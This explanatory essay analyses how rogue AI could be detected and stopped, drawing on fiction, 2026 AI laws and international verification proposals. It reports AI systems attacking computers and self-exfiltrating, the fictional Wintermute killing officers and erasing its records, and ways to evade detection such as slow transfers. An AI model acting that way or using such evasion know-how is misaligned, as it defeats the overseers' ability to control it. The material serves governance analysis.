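# How imagined futures detect and stop stolen, copied or newly built rogue AI

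## What has to be caught, and the steps of catching it

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of anyone entitled to control it. For about a century, writers have imagined such systems and ways to catch them, such as police who license artificial minds, alarms that go off when someone steals one, and guardian computers that watch everything. Forecasters now use many of the same ideas in scenarios about the next few years. Whether any of these methods could work depends on what a rogue AI physically is and what detectable traces it leaves.

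Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. That criticism is fair where the word suggests a motive, but the definition above depends only on who controls the system and whether they have any right to. A stolen model that obediently serves its thief therefore counts as rogue, while a rude chatbot that its maker can correct does not.

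### Weights, training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a drive smaller than a paperback. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model.

Training is the computation that produces the weights, and inference is running the finished model. Both use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, while inference takes only about 2 × N FLOP for each token the model reads or writes.

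Training a mid-sized model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One AI chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second would need about 500 years, so the developer uses 16,000 chips for eleven or twelve days, drawing roughly 20 megawatts including cooling. The finished model, at one byte per weight, then runs on a single large chip that draws less power than a kettle. The biggest models need one or more servers for inference and far more than 16,000 chips for training, so training still takes far more hardware than inference.

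### Three cases and what each leaves to observe

People may steal a model by copying its weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the most direct sign of theft is the file going out. Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about two and a quarter hours. A thief can send it more slowly to avoid notice, and an employee who carries it out on a drive sends nothing over the network. Once the thief has the weights, the chips that run them look much like anybody else's. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes a theft of this kind.

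A model may also copy itself, which takes two separate acts. The first is exfiltration, which means moving the weights out of their holder's systems, whether a thief or the model does it. The second is self-replication, which means setting up a working copy on another machine. To get that machine, the model has to break into computers, rent them or trick somebody into lending them. It leaves the same outgoing file as a thief would, followed by intrusions, odd accounts and payments, and perhaps traffic between the copies.

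In the remaining case, somebody builds a dangerous model from scratch. There is no theft, copying or break-in to detect, but an outsider can look for industrial signs such as chip shipments, a large new electricity connection, or heat. The builders of a secret AI may control it perfectly well, and it is rogue only if a statute or treaty denies them the right to build it. Enforcers therefore need such a law before they need ways to detect new models.

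Open-weight models are harder to detect because anyone may download their weights. There is no theft to catch, since the download is lawful and looks like thousands of others. A builder who retrains such a model can also avoid most of the compute needed to build a new one, and so most of the electricity and chip use that would have revealed the project. The enforcer can then detect the model only by what it does once it is running.

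### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types of event: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. News coverage in 2026 tended to group different types together. AI systems had done the first two by October 2026, when Oliver Sourbut was writing. He called the other two hypothetical but perhaps near.

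Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to a computer, by technical means or by trickery. Sourbut puts the yearly damage from existing cybercrime in the trillions of dollars but judges it largely manageable, because defenders spend their time finding weaknesses at least as early as attackers do, and patching them. Breaking out, taken literally, is leaving an enclosure such as a sandbox, the sealed-off software environment in which developers test a model. An AI can do one without the other. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in summer 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, but none of the agents broke out of their sandboxes because, as Scientific American reported, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access.

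The distinction affects how an enforcer can stop the AI. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer while its weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can still stop it by stopping inference. After a full escape, a working copy runs on machines the developer does not control, so the developer can no longer stop it this way. Infiltration, again on the plain meaning of the word, would pose a different problem, because an AI that an organisation has let in and given a password commits no intrusion for a detector to find.

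### The enforcement chain

An enforcer has to complete six steps to catch any of these. Suppose a company keeps its model weights on a guarded cluster of computers, and at three in the morning one machine begins sending data to a rented server abroad.

1. A sign, meaning some difference that the threat makes in the world. Here, a machine that normally sends almost nothing is sending hundreds of gigabytes.
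2. A sensor that registers the sign. A program at the edge of the network counts the bytes each machine sends and raises an alarm above a set limit.
3. Attribution, which means establishing who or what is behind the event. The engineer on duty rules out a scheduled backup, finds a colleague's login on the transfer and telephones the colleague, who was asleep. Somebody has the password. It may be a thief and it may be the model.
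4. Authority to act. The engineer may cut the company's own link. Seizing the server abroad takes a court, and probably a foreign police force.
5. An intervention. The engineer cuts the link after fifty minutes and cancels the login. At one gigabit a second, 375 gigabytes have already gone.
6. A check that it worked. Staff read back through weeks of logs for slower transfers that stayed under the limit. They cannot look inside the server abroad, so they never become quite certain.

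Each step is another chance to fail. An enforcer with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the six steps has only a 53% chance of completing them all, if the steps are independent.

Different parties may carry out different steps. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. This public attribution might have taken much longer if the developer had been less forthcoming or if the models had had no developer behind them. The ability to detect rogue AI is also in doubt. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the laboratories quickly locked down their systems after that summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had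 not kept pace with what the models can do.

### Unexplained omniscience

Fictional enforcers often begin at step four, already aware of the threat, although the story gives no sign, sensor or error rate. We call this unexplained omniscience.

The error rate matters because even rare errors can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If the byte-counting program above examines 10,000 transfers a day and wrongly flags one harmless transfer in a thousand, it raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If a real theft happens once in five years, the engineer faces some 18,000 false alarms for every true one, and will probably have stopped responding to them. A guardian that watches all the world's computers has the same problem, multiplied by the number of computers.

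Nearly every novel fails this test if it is applied strictly, because novelists don't give false-alarm rates. A missing sign is the most serious of the three omissions, since it leaves engineers with nothing to build. Once somebody has named a sign, engineers can often build a sensor for it, and they can then measure the sensor's error rate. An explanation can also be complete but useless, as in *Terminator 2* (1991), where the heroes know which laboratory to destroy because a machine from the future has told them.

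None of this makes a bad story. The Turing Police in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) need to be frightening, and the AI Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels need to be wise, and a writer can achieve either without describing network monitoring. Chris Noessel, who writes about the technology shown in science fiction, gives a practical reason for the gap in Noessel (2018), *Untold AI*, which is that a film about a monitor has to explain the AI to the audience before it can explain the monitor. If the monitoring worked perfectly, the writer would also need another plot.

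### What fiction is evidence of

*Untold AI* comes closest to counting what screen fiction leaves out. Noessel noted what films and television shows from *Metropolis* (1927) onwards each suggest about AI. He then reduced manifestos by groups concerned with AI's future to a list of imperatives, and matched the two lists. Twenty-two imperatives had some counterpart on screen and 27 had none (29 on a later poster, after he added two more manifestos). He says the list of imperatives was his own interpretation, not science, so the exact totals deserve little weight.

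Two of the gaps bear directly on enforcement. The demand that AI be secure against wrongdoers is missing, which means that model theft, the case with the plainest physical sign, had hardly been a subject for film. The shows do include somebody keeping watch for malicious AI, but they lack the companion demand for new measurements that would reveal when an AI is becoming dangerous, so they again leave unexplained how the watcher would know.

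The study has aged in one respect. Noessel set aside the idea that an AI can copy itself, treating it as obvious and of secondary concern because copies of a beneficial AI do no harm. Enforcers have to consider copying, because switching off one machine may not stop an AI that has copied itself to others. The study also covers only film and television, and some of the most detailed imaginary enforcement is in novels.

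*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) helps explain why the gaps fall where they do. It compares nine ways of exploring what AI may bring, from novels and expert surveys to role-play, and names four pressures that make fiction less useful as guidance. Writers need to entertain, and they need to give the AI a body, or at least a face. The stories that win attention represent a narrow range of people and views, and nobody holds authors to account for misleading forecasts.

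Fiction probably misleads most here by needing to give the AI a body. About 74 per cent of the AIs in Noessel's survey are robots, which police can find, chase and shoot. Weights are a file, and destroying one copy leaves any others intact. The need to entertain also distorts the endings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom speaks of a "good story bias", and Hollywood usually wants the humans to win. A successful shutdown in fiction is therefore very weak evidence that a real one would succeed.

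Fiction can widen the list of options, but it cannot supply a detection rate. Avin credits it with unbridled imagination and with raising hard ethical questions. A novelist can show what living under an enforcer would be like, whom it would answer to and who would try to corrupt it, long before anyone drafts a law. Avin also finds that expert predictions tend to fare poorly, so experts' more sober scenarios are not necessarily reliable either. He prefers role-play informed by data and expertise, in which participants explore a future together. This is useful for studying enforcement because one participant can play the thief and try to evade capture.

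Together, the eight works below, from 1970 to 2025, depict most of the methods anyone has seriously proposed for detecting and stopping rogue AI. Theft by people is central to only one.

| Work | Date | Enforcer | Case it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film) | 1970 | The computer's own designers | Newly built: a defence AI that merges with its rival |
| *Neuromancer* (William Gibson, novel) | 1984 | The Turing Police, human investigators | Newly built: existing AIs joining into a forbidden one |
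| The Culture series (Iain M. Banks, novels and stories) | 1987–2012 | Minds, the AIs that run the society | Copies itself: self-replicating swarms |
| *Terminator 2* (film) | 1991 | Fugitives with knowledge of the future | Newly built: a project not yet finished |
| *Rainbows End* (Vernor Vinge, novel) | 2006 | Intelligence officers, with controlled chips and digital certificates | Unclear: an online agent of unknown origin |
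| *Person of Interest* (television) | 2011–2016 | A surveillance AI and a small human team | Newly built: a rival surveillance AI |
| *Transcendence* (film) | 2014 | Government agents and activists, with a computer virus | Copies itself: an uploaded mind spreading over the internet |
| *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, scenario) | 2025 | A company's security staff and monitoring AIs, then governments | Stolen by people, and newly built |

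## Human investigators and registers of permitted AI

The Turing Police of *Neuromancer* are probably fiction's best-known example of investigators using ordinary detective work to hold AI to a legal limit. They keep a register of lawful AIs, act under treaties, and follow money and travellers until they can make an arrest. They do most of this well but still fail to enforce the limit.

Their suspect, Wintermute, is one of two AIs owned by the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich and secretive family. Its programming drives it to merge with the other AI. The law forbids them to merge, and Wintermute cannot do it alone, so it recruits people. It turns a broken soldier into a front man called Armitage, who hires Molly, a mercenary, and Case, a hacker with a damaged nervous system. A black-market clinic in Chiba, Japan, repairs the damage so that Case can work.

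### A register with the culprit already on it

The authorities know a good deal about Wintermute before the story starts. LitCharts' *Neuromancer*, a study guide, puts it in Berne, with Swiss citizenship and owners who hold both the mainframe and the software. Case at first knows the other AI only as Rio, which is its Turing code, according to LitCharts' *Turing Police*. Both halves of the forbidden AI already have official identities, but the offence is joining them, which a list of separate machines cannot show.

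The law limits how intelligent AIs can become. Case tells Molly that the cleverest AIs are "as smart as the Turing heat is willing to let 'em get". Brians, in the university study guide *William Gibson*, takes the "heat" to be police who stop computers from becoming improperly intelligent and powerful. Gibson never explains how they measure intelligence.

The Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, tells Case about the destruct device. He says every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", and that the police will wipe one the nanosecond it starts working out how to make itself smarter. This is unexplained omniscience, because the novel doesn't describe the sensor that such a fast trigger would need. Nobody fires the device, although Wintermute spends the whole book arranging to expand itself. Gibson doesn't say why, but it may be because Wintermute schemes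 through people, so a device wired to its hardware would have nothing to detect.

### The trail from the clinic

Gibson is much more careful about the paper trail that the police find. Wintermute paid for Case's surgery with medical technology. According to the William Gibson Wiki, a fan encyclopaedia, the clinic's operator then applied for seven basic patents and turned out to own a controlling interest in three major medical research consortiums. This was unusual for a back-street surgeon, and the police call it Wintermute's first mistake.

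They traced Armitage's team to the Sprawl, the continuous city of the American east coast, lost track of it, and found it again as it left for Istanbul. Working backwards, they connected the team to a riot at Sense/Net, a media company, and asked the company to run an inventory, which showed that the recording of the Dixie Flatline was missing. Tracking the team in Istanbul was easy because Molly had alienated Armitage's contact in the Turkish secret police.

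A real investigator could observe all of these signs without any insight into what the AI is thinking: a patent filing, a change of ownership, a gap on a shelf, a border crossing, an informer with a grudge. Gibson gives no false-alarm rate, and plenty of small firms file surprising patents for innocent reasons, but following up a patent takes only a few hours.

It is harder to establish who is behind an AI's actions. The Flatline cannot see how anyone would tell a move by the parent company from a move the AI makes on its own. Molly and the Finn, a dealer in stolen goods, know the law denies AIs any autonomy, so they immediately assume that the owners are controlling Armitage, when in fact the AI is acting on its own.

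### The arrest and what follows

Three agents, Michèle, Roland and Pierre, arrest Case in his hotel room on Freeside, a resort in orbit, on a charge of conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence. Roland says the treaties give the agents a great deal of flexibility, and that they create more where they need it. According to LitCharts, Case can go to Switzerland as a pawn in the trial of an AI, or home to face charges of data invasion, larceny and a public mischief that killed fourteen people. The second option is realistic, because prosecutors often charge an established crime when a novel one is hard to prove.

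As the agents walk Case out across a footbridge, a pilotless microlight aircraft swings down and partly decapitates Pierre. Roland gives chase, and a gardening robot drops out of a tree and kills him. SuperSummary's *Neuromancer*, another study guide, confirms that Wintermute kills all three agents with the resort's security and maintenance drones. Case completes the job and the two AIs merge. The merged AI erases the Turing records, as LitCharts notes in its account of the last chapter, so any later investigator would have no file on the case.

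The agents were slow to act. They may have been the three young French tourists whom Case keeps noticing, which the William Gibson Wiki presents as possible and LitCharts as certain. If so, they watched him for at least two days before arresting him. They also arrested him on the suspect AI's own ground. Tessier-Ashpool owns all of Freeside, and Wintermute could seize the systems that ran the machines along the path.

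A better-run force could fix some of these problems by isolating the computer in Berne before acting against any accomplice, making its arrests away from remotely controlled machinery, and keeping its files on paper. It would still be slower than the AI. Detectives can take weeks only while the AI still needs human help, because its helpers have to travel, sleep and spend their wages.

### What it costs to license every robot

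The machines in Cory Doctorow's story "I, Robot" (2005) are cheap and everywhere, unlike the few expensive ones that Gibson's police watch. North America, now called UNATS, permits only one make of robot, which obeys the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov devised for his fictional robots (not to harm people, to obey them and to preserve itself). According to IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the premise comes from a weak point Doctorow saw in Asimov's stories, one company's ability to monopolise robot production. Doctorow explains the monopoly through intellectual property and locked software.

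Enforcing the monopoly takes many police. An agency called Social Harmony logs and analyses every keystroke. A detective can listen in on any phone, and his pistol records when, where and how he draws it. At a briefing, an official announces new customs agents, border patrols and detector vans, and tells the detectives to use informers and seized evidence to work up from street dealers to suppliers. The official's audits suggest that up to forty per cent of residents keep an illegal foreign set-top box at home.

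That figure means true alarms are so common that the police cannot tell which ones matter, the reverse of the false-alarm problem. Most of the boxes only play films, but a garage used parts from one to modify three teenagers' cars, and the crash that followed killed 22 people.

Evasion is also easy. Teenagers wear hooded tops fitted with infrared lights that blind the police robots' cameras, and illegal software circulates as printed code in books left in pay phones and toilets. The enforcers misuse their powers. The hero, a detective named Arturo, bugs his twelve-year-old daughter, sets a police robot to follow her and conceals evidence so that he can stay on her case. Social Harmony then uses the trace he left on her phone to track him. It also secretly builds the kind of robot it forbids, one without the Three Laws, to torture dissidents and put down uprisings.

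The story is biased against the raids, which look stupid because its unlicensed robots are cleverer and kinder than the licensed ones. A reader who thought unlicensed AI might kill millions would tolerate more detector vans. But the burden of the system depends on how many things the police have to watch, whatever those things are like. A state can supervise a few dozen companies with audits and fines. If the same capability later runs on a computer in a bedroom, the state has to extend its supervision to people's homes.

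### A prohibition nobody may read

In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Star Fraction* (1995), an authority called the US/UN leaves a vast number of tiny states to run themselves after a third world war but forbids certain research, including AI. The precise list of forbidden research is secret, and breaking the ban means death for everyone directly involved. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (41)*, calls the US/UN's laws "sometimes secret". The US/UN has technology police called the Stasis, spy satellites and, as a last resort, lasers in orbit.

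Kirkus Reviews describes the police taking a dangerous interest in the work of Janis Taine, a scientist who studies memory drugs. But the AI emerges from financial software that has evolved, and a mercenary, Moh Kohn, wakes it by accident. Nobody had set out to build an AI, so a licensing office would have had no application to refuse.

The authority's final option, using the lasers to burn civilisation back to the Stone Age, would do more harm than most of the things it might prevent. Secrecy also discourages the people best placed to help. Researchers cannot avoid illegal work if they cannot find out what is illegal, and those who discover something alarming will keep quiet if involvement carries a death sentence. Any system that relies on reports needs to make its rules public and ensure that informants are not harmed for reporting.

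### What developers have to report in 2026

Real laws set public thresholds based on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The Commission must publish a list of these models, which is the nearest thing to a Turing Registry, and it can add a model on its own initiative. The 16,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach that threshold after about eighteen days of training. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, which the same cluster would take six months to reach.

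| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadlines | Maximum penalty | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (Commission can fine developers since August 2026) | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Two weeks to notify a model; serious incidents "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market |
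| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with yearly revenue over $500 million | 15 days for a critical safety incident; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | No agency; only a court |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours for a safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No agency; only a court |

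Compute is a rough measure of danger. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example would fall below both thresholds. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who retrains an existing model takes on the original developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original compute. The AI Act also exempts military models and pre-market research. Developers calculate their own compute totals. The Commission can demand documents and test a model, but confirming how much compute went into it would require inspecting the data centre.

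The deadlines are long for an emergency. Over the one-gigabit link described earlier, a thief could send a one-terabyte model 32 times within New York's 72 hours and about 160 times within California's fifteen days. The clock also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so Sense/Net, which checked its shelves only after a police request, would still have been in compliance.

California's definitions leave a larger gap. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident there only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even without an injury, if it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies Europe's AI Act is stricter. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach,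 and it expressly includes a model's exfiltration of its own weights.

### Who may switch a model off

No official in the EU, California or New York has anything like the shotgun wired to every AI in *Neuromancer*. The European Commission's power comes closest. It can have a model recalled from the market and fine a developer that refuses, but a recall doesn't erase the weights. California's attorney general can sue for penalties, but only a judge could order a model stopped.

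California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to carry out a full shutdown before they began training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so it left out the copies an enforcer would worry about most, such as stolen ones. The Turing Police can assume that the AI stays in the machine with the device attached, but a stolen copy would run on a different machine.

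In practice, enforcement comes after the event. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after Hugging Face announced the intrusion by OpenAI's models. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because the company's safeguards were inadequate, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A judgment against the company could make every developer spend more on containment. That would perhaps be a larger effect than a $1 million fine would have on a firm with revenue above $500 million. But the state would have nobody to sue if nobody admitted to owning the AI.

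### No international force

The Turing agents pursue one case through Japan, America and Turkey and into orbit under a single set of treaties. The William Gibson Wiki suggests they are modeled on Interpol, but Interpol's staff don't make arrests. They circulate notices, and national police decide whether to act on them.

Governments have not got even that far with AI. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Alerts shared only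 among the signatories would miss the two governments with the most AI development to police.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). If governments met that deadline, they would have a framework by late 2027 but would still have to negotiate powers of search, arrest and seizure, which states are reluctant to share. For some years, an investigator who traces a rogue AI to a server abroad will therefore depend on the local police agreeing to help.

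### Do registers catch only the honest?

Critics object that registers will only include people who were never going to be a problem, because anyone who steals an AI or builds one in secret will not register it.

A register still helps a little against those who ignore it. It makes failing to register itself an offence, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove the model is dangerous. It also shortens the search, because investigators who find a company with many AI chips can check whether it has declared what it is doing with them. The stronger reply is that informants and paper trails will expose whoever stays off the list, as they exposed Case.

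Some laws now protect informants. California forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but this covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive now applies to breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office opened its own confidential channel in November 2025. None of these measures would help the informers in *Neuromancer*, a crooked surgeon who gave the plot away out of greed and a secret policeman who did so out of resentment.

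Informants are more useful when more people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure within the year, and a group of ten has about a 10% chance. These figures depend heavily on the assumed 1%. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes estimated the rate from three real secrets that eventually came out. He got roughly four in a million per person per year, on assumptions that favour the people keeping the secret. At that rate, the 200-person project has less than one chance in a thousand of exposure in a year.

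The true rate for an AI project probably lies between the two and will vary with the employer. Grimes counted everyone in large organisations, most of whom knew little. Engineers at a private company change jobs, talk to friends elsewhere and may now have legal protection. Staff of a secret state programme hold security clearances and risk prison if they talk. Informants are therefore a decent defence against a company that hides a large model from its regulator, but a poor one against a government that hides one.

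The reply holds against an AI that has copied itself for as long as the AI needs people. It has no employees who could inform on it, but it may have to pay somebody, as Wintermute paid the clinic, or rent computers from a cloud company that checks its customers' identities. A thief who runs a stolen mid-sized model on a single chip at home may need nobody else. That person has no staff and files no patents, and the electricity bill will look ordinary.

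## Finding the data centres where a new AI is trained

Training a large new model takes far more electricity than running a stolen one at home. The builder needs thousands of scarce chips, a grid connection, cooling equipment and people to install it all. Most of this has to be in place before training starts, so an enforcer may have months to notice, whereas a thief may need only a few hours.

### A ban on large power sources

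In Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War* (1984), a world government called the Peace Authority tries to stop dangerous inventions by banning the energy sources they need. It began as a group of officials who stole the secret of "bobbles", impenetrable spherical force fields, and used them to shut away the world's armies. Fifty years later it forbids anyone else to build vehicles or high-density power sources, or to do nuclear or biological experiments. Looking for large power supplies is also one of the main ideas for finding secret AI training, though the ban in the novel isn't aimed at AI.

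Vinge is fairly specific about how to spot a hidden reactor. Just before the Authority takes over, an Air Force captain named Allison Parker surveys the ground from orbit. Over the Livermore laboratory in California, her instruments pick up a high-intensity reactor that somebody has tried to hide. She recognises it as new because she knows what such reactors look like and this one isn't on the official lists. Her secret "deep-probing" equipment is imaginary, but the method is sound because she has a physical sign, a sensor and a register to check her findings against.

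Once in power, the Authority has spy satellites and agents on the ground. One agent finds a device for genetic research in a Yakima hospital, and the Authority encloses the city in a bobble. People outside believe the ten thousand inhabitants suffocated, but the oldest bobbles later open and release their occupants unharmed. Visitors to a secret meeting at the hero's house work outdoors only in the shade and never in groups of more than three, presumably because of the satellites.

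The ban fails because the technology stops needing much power. Engineers called Tinkers obey the rules about energy and still develop better electronics than the Authority has. The hero, Paul Naismith, discovered how to make bobbles. Kirkus Reviews (1984) recounts that he and his apprentice now build a generator that makes them with little power, and plan to defeat the Authority. A search for large reactors would not find this generator.

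### How many chips a training run needs

A simple formula gives the size of the cluster that a secret AI project would need:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, would need about 32,000 chips if it lasted 90 days and each chip had a top speed of 10^15 FLOP a second and 40% utilisation. Each chip would contribute 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts. These inputs are illustrative, and a real project could differ on all of them.

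Buying the chips also leaves a financial trail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100s, which run at about this speed, cost roughly $500,000. At that price, 32,000 H100s cost about $1 billion.

A builder who spreads the same run over a full year needs only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. But the project must then stay secret for four times as long, and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished.

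### Finding the site and finding out what it does

Two papers set out in detail how states could check on each other's AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on locating chips and checking what people use them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

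| Method | What it sees | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records and chip counts | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | Smuggled chips, and older ones that nobody recorded | Can start now, if suppliers and governments cooperate |
| Satellite and infrared images | New buildings, substations, cooling equipment and heat | What the chips are computing; small or well-hidden sites | Available now, as a supplement |
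| Power draw | Large electricity users, and changes in a known site's load | Private generators; training disguised as other work | Meters exist; telling workloads apart reliably needs research |
| Inspections | The number of chips at a site, and whether any leave | Sites the inspectors don't know about | Can start now, with access |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether a known site is doing what its operator declared | Undeclared sites | Needs research and new equipment |
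| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Plans, orders and secret sites | Small, loyal teams | Available now, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Satellites are good at finding possible sites. Nearly all of the 45 megawatts turns into heat, which fans or cooling towers have to release and an infrared camera can detect. Ordinary images can show a building and its substation going up, though someone building an AI could avoid new construction by renting space in an existing data centre. A data centre that streams films also looks much the same from above and gives off the same kind of heat. Inspectors can use the images to decide where to visit, but they need another way to learn what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues therefore leave satellite images out of the six layers and class them as a less robust supplement.

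Electricity records have similar limits. A utility knows which customers draw 45 megawatts, but some of them will be smelters or cryptocurrency mines, and a data centre with its own gas turbines may not appear in the records. Inside a known data centre, the pattern of power use may help distinguish training from other work. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government is trying to hide something. It would be easier if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

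Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can start at the factories and follow each chip to its destination. They can then visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Later, chips could instead report their own location, as the next section describes.

The count has to be nearly complete. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had ten million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would still be enough to do the run in the worked example three times over. So they think it isn't enough to track new chips and wait for the old ones to become a negligible fraction. They also wouldn't rely on voluntary declarations, because each government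 would assume the other was hiding some chips.

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can check whether it is being used for a forbidden training run. The operator logs every chip's work. Inspectors re-run a sample of the logged jobs on a computer that both sides trust, then add up the chip-hours that remain unexplained. The run in the worked example needs about 69 million chip-hours. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their time, about 11 million chip-hours are left unexplained over 90 days, too few for that run. At a site with a million chips, the unexplained 5% would be more than enough. Scher and Thiergart say a trusted computer would be hard to achieve, because neither side will want to run its secret code on a machine the other might have tampered with.

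Several independent checks improve the enforcer's odds because only one has to expose a secret project, whereas every step in the enforcement chain has to succeed. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of exposing a project, the project would escape all six less than 2% of the time. With only the three layers that rely on people, it would escape 12.5% of the time. Those three need the least preparation, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers may be less independent than they look, because a government that frightens its engineers out of reporting a project can also coach them for interviews.

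### The agreement MIRI researchers drafted

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, is much stricter than any of the laws described earlier. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until somebody can build it safely, which they think might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no permission.

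The ban therefore starts at a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), another review of such proposals, finds that they generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. It describes training compute as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. Inspectors would still have to test whether a model that exceeds the threshold is dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so their agreement would have banned both.

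Such a low limit makes cheating harder to detect. By the formula above, a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 320 chips and 450 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can draw. The draft therefore relies mainly on controlling chips, and would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. However, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in eighteen days, so someone with a legal cluster could carry out a run that needs approval without asking for it.

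Police and intelligence agencies would locate the chips by combining supply records, compulsory declarations, power monitoring and tips from whistleblowers. They could also use challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site. At monitored sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would need fewer visits as engineers developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips.

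Because the plan lets countries keep their chips, one that threw out the inspectors could start a forbidden training run almost at once. If everybody had dismantled their chips and chip factories, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild them first. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can go on using existing AI. They rely on the coalition to respond quickly, first with sanctions and then, if those fail, with harsher measures to disrupt the project.

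They also answer the objection that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. They argue that the race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but someone who expects it to take fifty years could reasonably see the inspectors as the bigger threat. Baker and colleagues would reduce the risk of abuse by limiting oversight to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the monitoring equipment.

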